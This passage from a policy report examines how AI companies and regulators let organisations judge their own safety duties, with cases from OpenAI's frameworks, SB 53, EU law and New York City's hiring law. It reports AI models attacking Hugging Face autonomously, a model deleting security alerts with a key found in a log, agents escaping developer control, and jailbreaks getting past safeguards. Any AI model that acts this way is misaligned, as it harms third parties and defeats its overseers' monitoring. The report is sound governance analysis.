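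Critics object that a commitment gives little assurance if the company that made it can relax it. The forum version of *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A safety promise matters most when keeping it would hurt the company, usually by letting a competitor get ahead. A competitor clause releases the company in just that situation. It may also weaken other companies' resolve, since each company knows that the others will relax their safeguards if it does.

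Writing the exception down still has some advantages. A company under severe pressure might quietly break an absolute promise or redefine its terms, whereas OpenAI has to announce that it is using its clause. A conditional promise can also encourage cooperation, because competitors have less to fear from adopting strict safeguards if a company says it will match them. This requires companies to be able to check on one another, and neither framework gives competitors a way to do so.

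Both companies now call for government action. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation to slow it. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls for collective action among developers combined with government intervention. These proposals are consistent with the collective action argument, because a rule that binds every company would remove the need for a competitor clause.

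Companies can also pause without such a rule. OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These pauses weaken the claim that a company cannot stop alone, even briefly. But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it wants, unless it has promised to wait until its safeguards are adequate.

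### The three frameworks compared

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of competitors' conduct | Determines whether Anthropic must delay | Can justify lower safeguards | In the February 2025 version, adoption of safeguards "may depend on" other developers |
| If competitors' conduct is unclear | No duty to delay | Safeguards stay in place | Not specified in the February 2025 clause |
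| Who decides on thresholds and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust too if marginal risk plays "a major role" | Chief executive or a designated person, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can reverse the decision | Google DeepMind, by internal judgement |
| Who is told, and whether reasons are published | Board, Trust and staff; redacted reasons in a Risk Report every three to six months | Board committee; redacted reasons for major releases; public notice if OpenAI uses the competitor clause | Outside parties "where required or appropriate" |
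| Who can amend it | Board, after consulting the Trust | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Google DeepMind, which has published four versions since May 2024 |

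## How have AI companies used this discretion, and does the law limit it?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each given a model stronger safeguards because they could not rule out that it had reached a capability threshold. OpenAI has also released a model without a safeguard that its framework appeared to require, and said the wording was ambiguous. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but a developer can comply by relying on an exception it wrote itself. EU law is stricter, because a company's duty to reduce systemic risks does not depend on the contents of its framework.

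### When doubt led to more safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections its policy required for models that could significantly help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It applied them because it could no longer rule out that the model had this ability, although it had not established that it did.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It rated the system High for biological and chemical risk without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), ChatGPT agent was the first system the company deployed at that level, and the company has since treated the GPT-5 models as High too.

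In these cases, whoever thought the model was safe bore the burden of persuasion. Suppose a company's testers estimate a 30 percent chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If they must show that it has, the company releases the model without the safeguards, but if they must rule it out, the safeguards apply.

Both companies had prepared for these decisions, which made it easier to be cautious. OpenAI had described its planned biology safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold. Anthropic had also made its own standard easier to meet by relaxing its requirement on insider threats about a week before it released Claude Opus 4.

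### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI tested it on hacking puzzles, known flaws in web applications, and simulated attacks on whole networks. It was the first model to reach the preset level on all three tests, and it completed 12 of the 15 simulated attacks, while its predecessor completed eight. OpenAI considers such results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it wrote that it could not "rule out" High capability and applied safeguards against misuse.

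OpenAI's framework also requires the company to protect itself against misalignment before it uses a model with High cybersecurity capability internally on a large scale. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by sabotaging research or evading monitoring. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, complained that OpenAI did not appear to have taken this precaution. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the complaint five days after OpenAI published the system card.

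OpenAI replied that it needs these protections only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It had already said this in a note in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

The wording supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI sets out each capability in a table with separate columns for risks and safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the risks column, but the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" without mentioning autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

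OpenAI's reading has some support, though. The safeguard is meant to address the risk described beside it, and a model that cannot work alone for long is less able to escape its monitors. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards for models that combine long-range autonomy with a High capability. That rule would add little for cybersecurity if every High model needed the safeguards anyway.

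The framework already let OpenAI make its argument about autonomy in a report on misalignment safeguards, which can include the claim that the model "is not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously". OpenAI could have accepted that the safeguard applied, made this claim, and had its Safety Advisory Group judge whether the evidence was good enough. Instead, it treated the model's lack of autonomy as a reason not to write a report. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not be adequate for such a report.

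The evidence on autonomy was thin. OpenAI wrote that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. Some results in the system card point towards autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of work. During one simulated attack, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts. But the model solved none of the challenges in a planning test by the security company Irregular, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert behaviour.

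OpenAI's spokesperson told Nolan that the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the model did not demonstrate long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove this. OpenAI treated uncertainty about the same model in opposite ways. It could not rule out High cybersecurity capability, so it added safeguards against misuse. It also could not measure autonomy well, but decided that the safeguards for autonomy did not apply.

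OpenAI also had to judge whether the safeguards it did apply were good enough. Its testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that consistently get past a model's protections, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. This jailbreak got past the safeguards on 78 percent of test requests when allowed up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI decided these results should not block the release because attackers would still face monitoring and bans. It promised to fix the weaknesses.

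California's Attorney General, who enforces the state's AI safety law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation of the Midas Project's complaint.

### Did the models that attacked Hugging Face reach Critical?

OpenAI's reading became harder to rely on in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, and a more capable unreleased model attacked Hugging Face. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asking "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI says its rule requires protections against misalignment for models with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy.

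Johnston and Calvin also thought that the models appeared to meet the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

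Johnston acknowledged that the phrase about severity is open to dispute, since the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been among the most serious. That doubt affects only the first route. For the second, OpenAI would have to argue that the strategy was not new, that Hugging Face was not well protected, or that the models were given more than a general goal.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. On 7 August it wrote that it had assessed previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", as High rather than Critical. It did not separately mention the unreleased model, whose rating mattered most.

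### Astra and the promise to halt

In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which had no part in the attack. This seemed to trigger its promise to halt until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. However, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls. Besides its two-week training pause, it held back its largest planned run but continued smaller-scale training and tests.

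OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model on 3 September, 27 days after it first announced its doubts.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how one reads the promise. OpenAI could say that the new security controls were the Critical standard, so work that met them could continue. It could also say that the duty to halt began only when it confirmed the rating. The second argument fits poorly with OpenAI's earlier decisions, in which doubt was enough to trigger safeguards. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but it released Astra before publishing an update.

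OpenAI's tests found large improvements in Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But Astra failed to refuse about one in twelve of the hacking requests, so stopping those depended on other layers of protection. The framework doesn't specify how many failures are too many, so it is impossible to tell from these results whether Astra passed.

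OpenAI defended its releases of both GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra by saying that its safeguards were adequate, rather than by invoking its competitor clause. It would have to announce any use of that clause, but competitors can influence its decisions without an announcement. OpenAI's framework tells its Safety Advisory Group to consider the risk from other companies' models, and any public evidence of their safeguards, when judging whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. If a rival releases a dangerous model, the group could conclude that a safeguard is now sufficient, and OpenAI would not have to say that it had lowered a requirement.

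### The missing risk tiers

A later complaint by the Midas Project involves less interpretation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices match legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework commits OpenAI to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra.

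OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had assessed the models under that framework, which covers cybersecurity and biological weapons in detail. But the framework has no category for loss of control, and in 2025 OpenAI removed the category for persuasion, which is close to harmful manipulation. The older assessments therefore cannot fully replace the missing tiers.

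OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about whether it had promised to publish them. If it did not assign them, it broke a rule it had written only months earlier to satisfy the law.

### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it after vetoing a different AI safety bill the year before, according to *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a summary by the law firm O'Melveny. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion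 in damage.

The law requires a company to describe how it sets thresholds, applies safeguards and decides whether to release a model, but it sets no minimum threshold or safeguard, so the company chooses the content. Johnston told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

A company can therefore comply with SB 53 by relying on an exception in its own framework. For example, a clause might let the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model. A company that does so has followed its framework if it meets the clause's conditions and describes its decision honestly. A court could review whether the company met those conditions, but not whether the clause was a good idea.

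The law gives less protection to an exception that the company did not write down. If OpenAI's framework did require misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a note about what the company had meant does not obviously excuse the company. A judge, not OpenAI, would have to decide what the framework required. This assumes that SB 53 bound OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework in February, before it published the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI responded to the complaint by saying that it complied with the law, and did not tell Nolan that the law was irrelevant.

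SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company follows its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption could protect OpenAI's public claims about GPT-5.3-Codex even if OpenAI misread its framework, but it does not apply to the separate duty to follow the framework.

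A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore relax a rule, release a model under the relaxed rule and explain the change a few weeks later. OpenAI released Astra less than 30 days after its first announcement about the model.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. For the smallest company covered, that is no more than 0.2 percent of yearly revenue. Delaying a major model could easily cost more, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent unless a court counts many violations.

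New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. It too requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and penalises false statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have limited self-written exceptions, because a court could have found a release unlawful even if the company's framework allowed it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

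### Models still in testing

SB 53 requires companies to report certain serious incidents to the state, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, and that OpenAI had revealed it voluntarily.

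In August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models in training and evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That requirement would cover what happened to Hugging Face, but not an agent that takes over its own developer's systems. OpenAI did, though, separately ask for stronger rules to stop models from getting around internal security controls.

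The frameworks have a similar gap. OpenAI applies its Frontier Governance Framework to models it has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk is that they circumvent oversight. A company can define its framework's scope as well as its exceptions, so if it leaves testing out of the scope, nothing it does during a test can violate the framework.

### What EU law adds

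The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, asks companies to write a comparable document. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the AI Act's requirements for models with systemic risk. The four categories in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework come from the code.

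| | California's SB 53 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the framework | Publish within 30 days if material | Send to the Commission's AI Office within five business days |
| Reasons | Publish a justification | Record how and why the framework changed |
| False statements | Banned if materially false or misleading, unless reasonable and made in good faith | Fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission |
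| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Effect of a self-written exception | Using it can count as compliance | Using it does not settle whether the company met its duty to reduce risk |

Companies also have a good deal of freedom under the code. They define their own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable. They should go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by those criteria.

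The AI Act itself, by contrast, requires providers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a company to take further measures. Even if a company could show that its framework allowed it to lower its safeguards because a rival had none, the Commission could still find that it had not done enough. The Commission has been able to impose fines only since August 2026, and it has not yet had to rule on a company's use of such an exception.

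### Suing over broken promises

US authorities have also turned to older laws. In *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state officials told OpenAI in August that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer protection law. California's attorney general sued in November. The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

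California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. He claims that OpenAI assured people it tested its models under strict control while deliberately leaving out or removing protections during training and experiments. He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those remedies could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53.

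An exception in the company's framework would be a weaker defence against a claim of nuisance or deception. A nuisance claim concerns the danger to the public, regardless of what the company promised. A deception claim depends on what the company led people to believe, and an exception deep in a technical document may not correct a reassuring public statement.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. The court has not yet tested Bonta's allegations.

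Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered his subpoenas mainly with public information and a few dozen redacted communications. If he is right, even an official with subpoena power could not readily find out whether OpenAI had followed its own rules.

### Assessors inside the companies

On the day California sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They work on site, can talk to employees and must disclose conflicts of interest. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

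Assessors with this access could have tested the central claim in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by checking how long the model worked alone on OpenAI's systems and whether the monitoring would have caught it misbehaving. The Midas Project could not check this from a system card. The assessors' usefulness depends on the scope of work they agree on with OpenAI, since an assessor who studies only a model's alignment may never see how the company decided which safeguards applied.

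The assessors only advise, and OpenAI's leadership still makes the decision under the Preparedness Framework. METR's earlier review of Anthropic made public a disagreement between the two over the automated-research threshold, but it also did not oblige Anthropic to change its finding.

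## Which safeguards make self-assessment reliable?

Self-assessment is more reliable when an organisation must put its exemption on record and somebody with no stake in the decision checks a sample. New York City's law on hiring software has largely lacked both safeguards. Employers there decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and researchers who looked for the audit reports it requires found them at only 18 of 391 employers. The researchers could not tell how many of the other 373 had broken the law. Canadian government departments instead answer a scored questionnaire and publish the results, while South Korean companies can ask a ministry for a ruling.

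### Why let the regulated party decide?

Whoever builds or runs a system usually knows more about it than a regulator does. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) made this argument about food and chemical plants in *Management-Based Regulation*, where they studied rules that require firms to analyse their own hazards and plan how to control them. They concluded that such rules can work well when firms differ widely and regulators find it hard to monitor results. Both conditions hold for AI. A hiring tool has little in common with software that runs a water supply, and an inspector cannot detect bias from one rejected application.

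In US meat processing, for example, inspectors had long checked carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely reveals microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to find the points in its process where it could control contamination, set a limit for each, and keep records of how it stayed within those limits. The plant chose the limits and methods because it knew its own machinery. Coglianese and Lazer add that managers are more likely to follow rules they helped write, and that firms with some freedom may find cheaper solutions.

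Lists are also too broad, so somebody has to separate the harmless uses on them from the dangerous ones. Regulators often lack the staff to do this, although the shortage matters more in some settings than in others. Approving every determination in the 2025 inventories would have required OMB to read 110 files, which a small team could do, but New York City's regulator would have to examine the hiring methods of every employer in the city.

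The food and chemical rules are only a partial precedent. A meat plant decides how to control its hazards, and inspectors can read its records and take their own samples, but it cannot decide whether the rules apply to it. Similarly, the US chemical-safety rule applies to any firm that holds more than a set amount of a listed substance. AI rules often let the regulated party decide whether they apply at all, which is an earlier and more valuable decision. A firm's superior knowledge is a good reason to let it choose its methods, but a weaker reason to let it choose whether it has any duties.

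Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, also say that delegation should be "neither wholesale nor unconditional". Under what they call enforced self-regulation, a firm writes its own rules, the state approves them, and the state enforces them if the firm does not. Under California's SB 53, AI companies write their own frameworks, but no official approves them.

### Why not?

A company gains from wrongly exempting a dangerous tool, because it saves the cost of the safeguards while other people bear the harm. If it wrongly treats a harmless tool as high-risk, it pays for the mistake itself. Even a manager acting in good faith will, under a deadline, look harder for reasons to exempt a tool than for reasons not to.

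The owner of a bad system has the most to gain from skipping the tests, because testing would expose its faults and lead to expensive repairs. An honest company with a sound product saves only the cost of the tests.

A wrong exemption is hard to detect. The job applicants in the hiring example never learn their scores, so they have no reason to complain. The exemption also removes the duty to test the tool, so the results that could have revealed the mistake may never exist.

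### When does a wrong exemption pay?

Two invented examples make the arguments more precise. In the first, a company must decide whether to exempt a system that it knows is high-risk. It gains if

cost saved > chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose the safeguards would cost a company €200,000 and the fine for wrongly exempting itself is €15 million. If the company thinks the chance of an authority catching it is below 200,000 ÷ 15,000,000, or 1 in 75, it can expect to save money by cheating.

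On these numbers, a €15 million fine would deter companies even if an authority caught only a few offenders, but a fine that large is close to a worst case for most companies. An EU provider that misclassified its system by mistake can also avoid the fine by correcting the error in time. With a fine of €1 million, the break-even chance of being caught rises to 20 percent. If only one in four of the companies caught has to pay that fine, the break-even chance rises to 80 percent, which no regulator is likely to achieve.

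The formula leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and the cost of repairing a product already on sale, all of which make cheating less attractive. It also assumes that companies work out the odds before deciding whether to comply, although many obey the law without doing so. US agencies face no fines, so the formula implies that they should exempt everything, yet they labelled 445 uses high-impact in 2025. Professional duty, inspectors general and fear of bad publicity must be part of the reason.

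The second example concerns society's costs rather than the company's. A list covers 100 systems, of which 60 are dangerous and 40 are harmless. Their owners exempt 36 of the harmless systems and 6 of the dangerous ones. They judged fairly well, clearing 90 percent of the harmless systems and only 10 percent of the dangerous ones, but one in seven exempted systems is still dangerous.

Let C be the cost of compliance for one system, and H the average harm from wrongly exempting one. The exemption avoids 36C of unnecessary spending and causes 6H of harm, so it is worthwhile only if H is less than 6C. If compliance costs €200,000 per system, the average harm must be below €1.2 million. The owners also save 6C on the dangerous systems. Counting that as a benefit would raise the limit to 7C, but the rule is meant to require that spending.

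The result depends heavily on how accurately the list picks out dangerous systems. If the error rates stay the same but only 10 of the 100 systems are dangerous, the owners exempt 81 harmless systems and one dangerous one, and self-exemption is worthwhile unless the harm from each exempted dangerous system exceeds 81C. If 90 are dangerous, the owners exempt nine of each kind, and the limit falls to C. Self-exemption is therefore most useful when the list is badly drawn, and improving the list weakens the case for allowing it.

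Nobody knows these numbers in practice. The average can also hide a rare disaster. If five of the six wrong exemptions do no harm and the sixth costs €10 million, the average is about €1.7 million and the exemption no longer pays. The calculation also leaves out the fact that companies keep the savings while applicants, patients or travellers suffer the harm.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers "automated employment decision tools". Since July 2023, an employer that uses one to hire or promote people in the city must have an independent auditor test it every year for differences by sex and race. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

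*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the main measure, the impact ratio, with an example. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The city requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

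An employer has these duties only if its tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules say a tool does this only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

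This test is narrower than the US federal and EU tests. If a score counts for 30 percent of a hiring decision and an interview for 35 percent, the law does not apply. A federal agency might still have to treat the score as "a principal basis" for the decision. In the EU, a tool that scores applicants is high-risk however the employer uses it.

The test also depends on how the employer uses the software, which outsiders cannot see. Two employers with identical software can correctly reach opposite conclusions about whether the law applies. In the hiring example, the recruiter rejected 1,800 people on the score alone, so the law should apply. But her employer could say that she gives experience more weight than the score, and an applicant could not check that claim.

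### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) tested the law about four months after it took effect. They randomly sampled 391 employers from a list built mainly from firms that had hired recent Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched these employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes per employer, as a determined job seeker might. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers checked what the students found and contacted the employers to ask what the search had missed.

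Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of a tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5 percent) had published an audit. The sampling list included employers that the researchers already knew had published audits, so the share among all the city's employers may well be lower.

The study does not establish how many of the 95 percent of employers without a published audit broke the law. An employer in this group may not use such a tool, or may have correctly decided that the law does not cover it. It may also have hidden its report on an obscure page of its website, not heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or be keeping a bad result secret. The public cannot distinguish these cases, so it cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

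When the researchers asked employers directly, 26 replied and 23 of them said the law did not apply. Those answers may be true, but the law gives job seekers no formal way to challenge them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

Suspiciously few of the published impact ratios, nine of 386, fell below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Auditors interviewed for Groves, Metcalf and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024) said that in their experience many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. An employer may have good reason to hide a poor ratio, because publishing it gives evidence to federal regulators and to applicants who want to sue.

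Gerchick and colleagues later searched for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. An industry report found that more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applications. This large gap proves little, because such software often but not always evaluates applicants, and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

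The law has probably changed some behaviour. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using these tools for jobs in the city. Wright and colleagues think the law's main benefit may be that it makes employers discuss what their tools do and whether they need them.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. The auditors tested that system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

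The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving auditors' independence, methods and data, and how companies published the results.

The department took the names of all 32 companies from lists of employers that had published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The city therefore checked employers that had accepted the law's duties and not those that had exempted themselves. An employer that published a flawed audit was more likely to be scrutinized than one that published nothing.

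The break-even formula suggests that the deterrent was weak. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation lasting a year. If an employer expects publishing a poor result to cost it $100,000 in fees and legal risk, it gains by staying silent when the chance of a full fine is below about 18 percent. If the Comptroller's 17 cases were all real violations, the city spotted roughly one in 17, or 6 percent, among companies whose reports it had. The chance of being caught was surely lower for silent companies.

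The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the cases the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm advises employers on bias audits, still expect more consistent enforcement.

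Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the department's commissioner. The law firm WilmerHale's warning to clients, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More investigators should help, but the department still has no register of employers that decided the law did not apply to them.

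### South Korea's official confirmation

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, AI is "high-impact" if it may significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or fundamental rights and operates in a listed sector, such as healthcare, energy or education. Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that a company must assess before deployment whether its system qualifies, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to assess it. High-impact systems need human oversight, a plan to protect users, and a meaningful explanation of their results.

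The ministry's draft decree of November 2025 set a 30-day limit for answering such requests. The Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry would weigh the area of use, the severity of the risk and the possible harm to fundamental rights.

Asking the ministry for confirmation helps a company that is unsure, and it shows the ministry difficult cases early. A company that wants to avoid the safeguards can choose not to ask. It is then in much the same position as an EU provider, except that it has passed up the chance to get an official answer, and a regulator could later ask why. The ministry also depends on the applicant's own description of its product, so a confirmation is reliable only if that description is accurate.

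Both industry and civil society criticized the draft decree. MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025) lists the procedure among the decree's five most disputed parts, and the technology trade group CCIA (2025) objected to how the government would decide which systems were high-impact. Civil-society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). The government promised at least a year of guidance before it imposes fines, so there has been little chance to see whether the procedure works when companies face penalties.

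### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's directive on automated decisions has applied to most federal departments since 2019. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it covers systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Because the directive covers systems that only support a decision, a department cannot exempt one on the grounds that an official makes the final decision.

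The department then fills in a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* converts into an impact level from 1 to 4. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the department must publish the final results before the system goes into production, and update them on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. Higher levels bring more duties. At level 2 and above, outside experts or other qualified reviewers examine the project, and the department publishes their review or a plain-language summary before launch.

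The department still assesses itself, but it has to answer many specific questions instead of one general one. If it gives a false answer about what data a system uses, a reader can disprove it, whereas lawyers can argue over whether the output is "a principal basis for the decision."

A department that scores just above the line between levels 1 and 2 can avoid peer review by changing a few doubtful answers. Wright and colleagues cite research in other fields showing that measurements become less reliable close to a threshold that matters. The questions also need updating, and Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, describes how officials have repeatedly revised both the questions and the scoring. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, consider the Canadian system more rigorous than the US inventory, but would add a public comment period and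 a duty to respond to the comments.

### The designs compared

The table covers the decision that a system falls outside the strict rules, and not the duties that apply once it is inside them.

| Design | Who decides | Burden of proof | Reasons published | Expiry | Outside audit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies, M-25-21 | Agency official; CAIO can reverse | Written reasons, no set standard | Summary required, sometimes missing | None | None | No fine |
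| EU, Article 6(3) | Provider | Written assessment, no set standard | Only the condition relied on | None | None, but authorities can check | Fine, often avoidable by correcting the error |
| EU, largest models | European Commission | Provider must clearly cast doubt on the presumption | Not required | None, but the Commission can reverse | The Commission reviews the evidence | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
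| New York City | Employer | None | None | None | None for the decision on coverage | $500–1,500 per violation per day |
| South Korea | Company, or the ministry if asked | Company must assess before deployment | None for AI found not high-impact | None fixed | Ministry, if asked | Fines, after at least a year of guidance |
| Canada | Department, by questionnaire | Answers to set questions | Results, before launch | Scheduled updates | Peer review from level 2 | No fine |
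| Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks | Company leadership | Set by the company | Redacted | Anthropic reports every three to six months | Some, with limited powers | In California, up to $1 million per violation |

New York City has the fewest safeguards in the table, although it was the first city to require outside bias audits of commercial hiring tools. It created a careful procedure for employers that accept the law's duties, but almost none for employers to follow when they decide those duties don't apply to them.

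### What each safeguard achieves, and what it costs

One safeguard is a factual test for which systems the law covers. Wright and colleagues would extend the New York law to any system that turns an applicant's data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. The EU treats ranking tools similarly. An authority can check what software produces far more easily than what a recruiter was thinking. The drawbacks are that careful employers no longer benefit from relying less on the tool, and some harmless scoring systems have to undergo testing. New York's experience is good evidence against basing coverage on how employers use a tool, but the EU's alternative has no track record yet.

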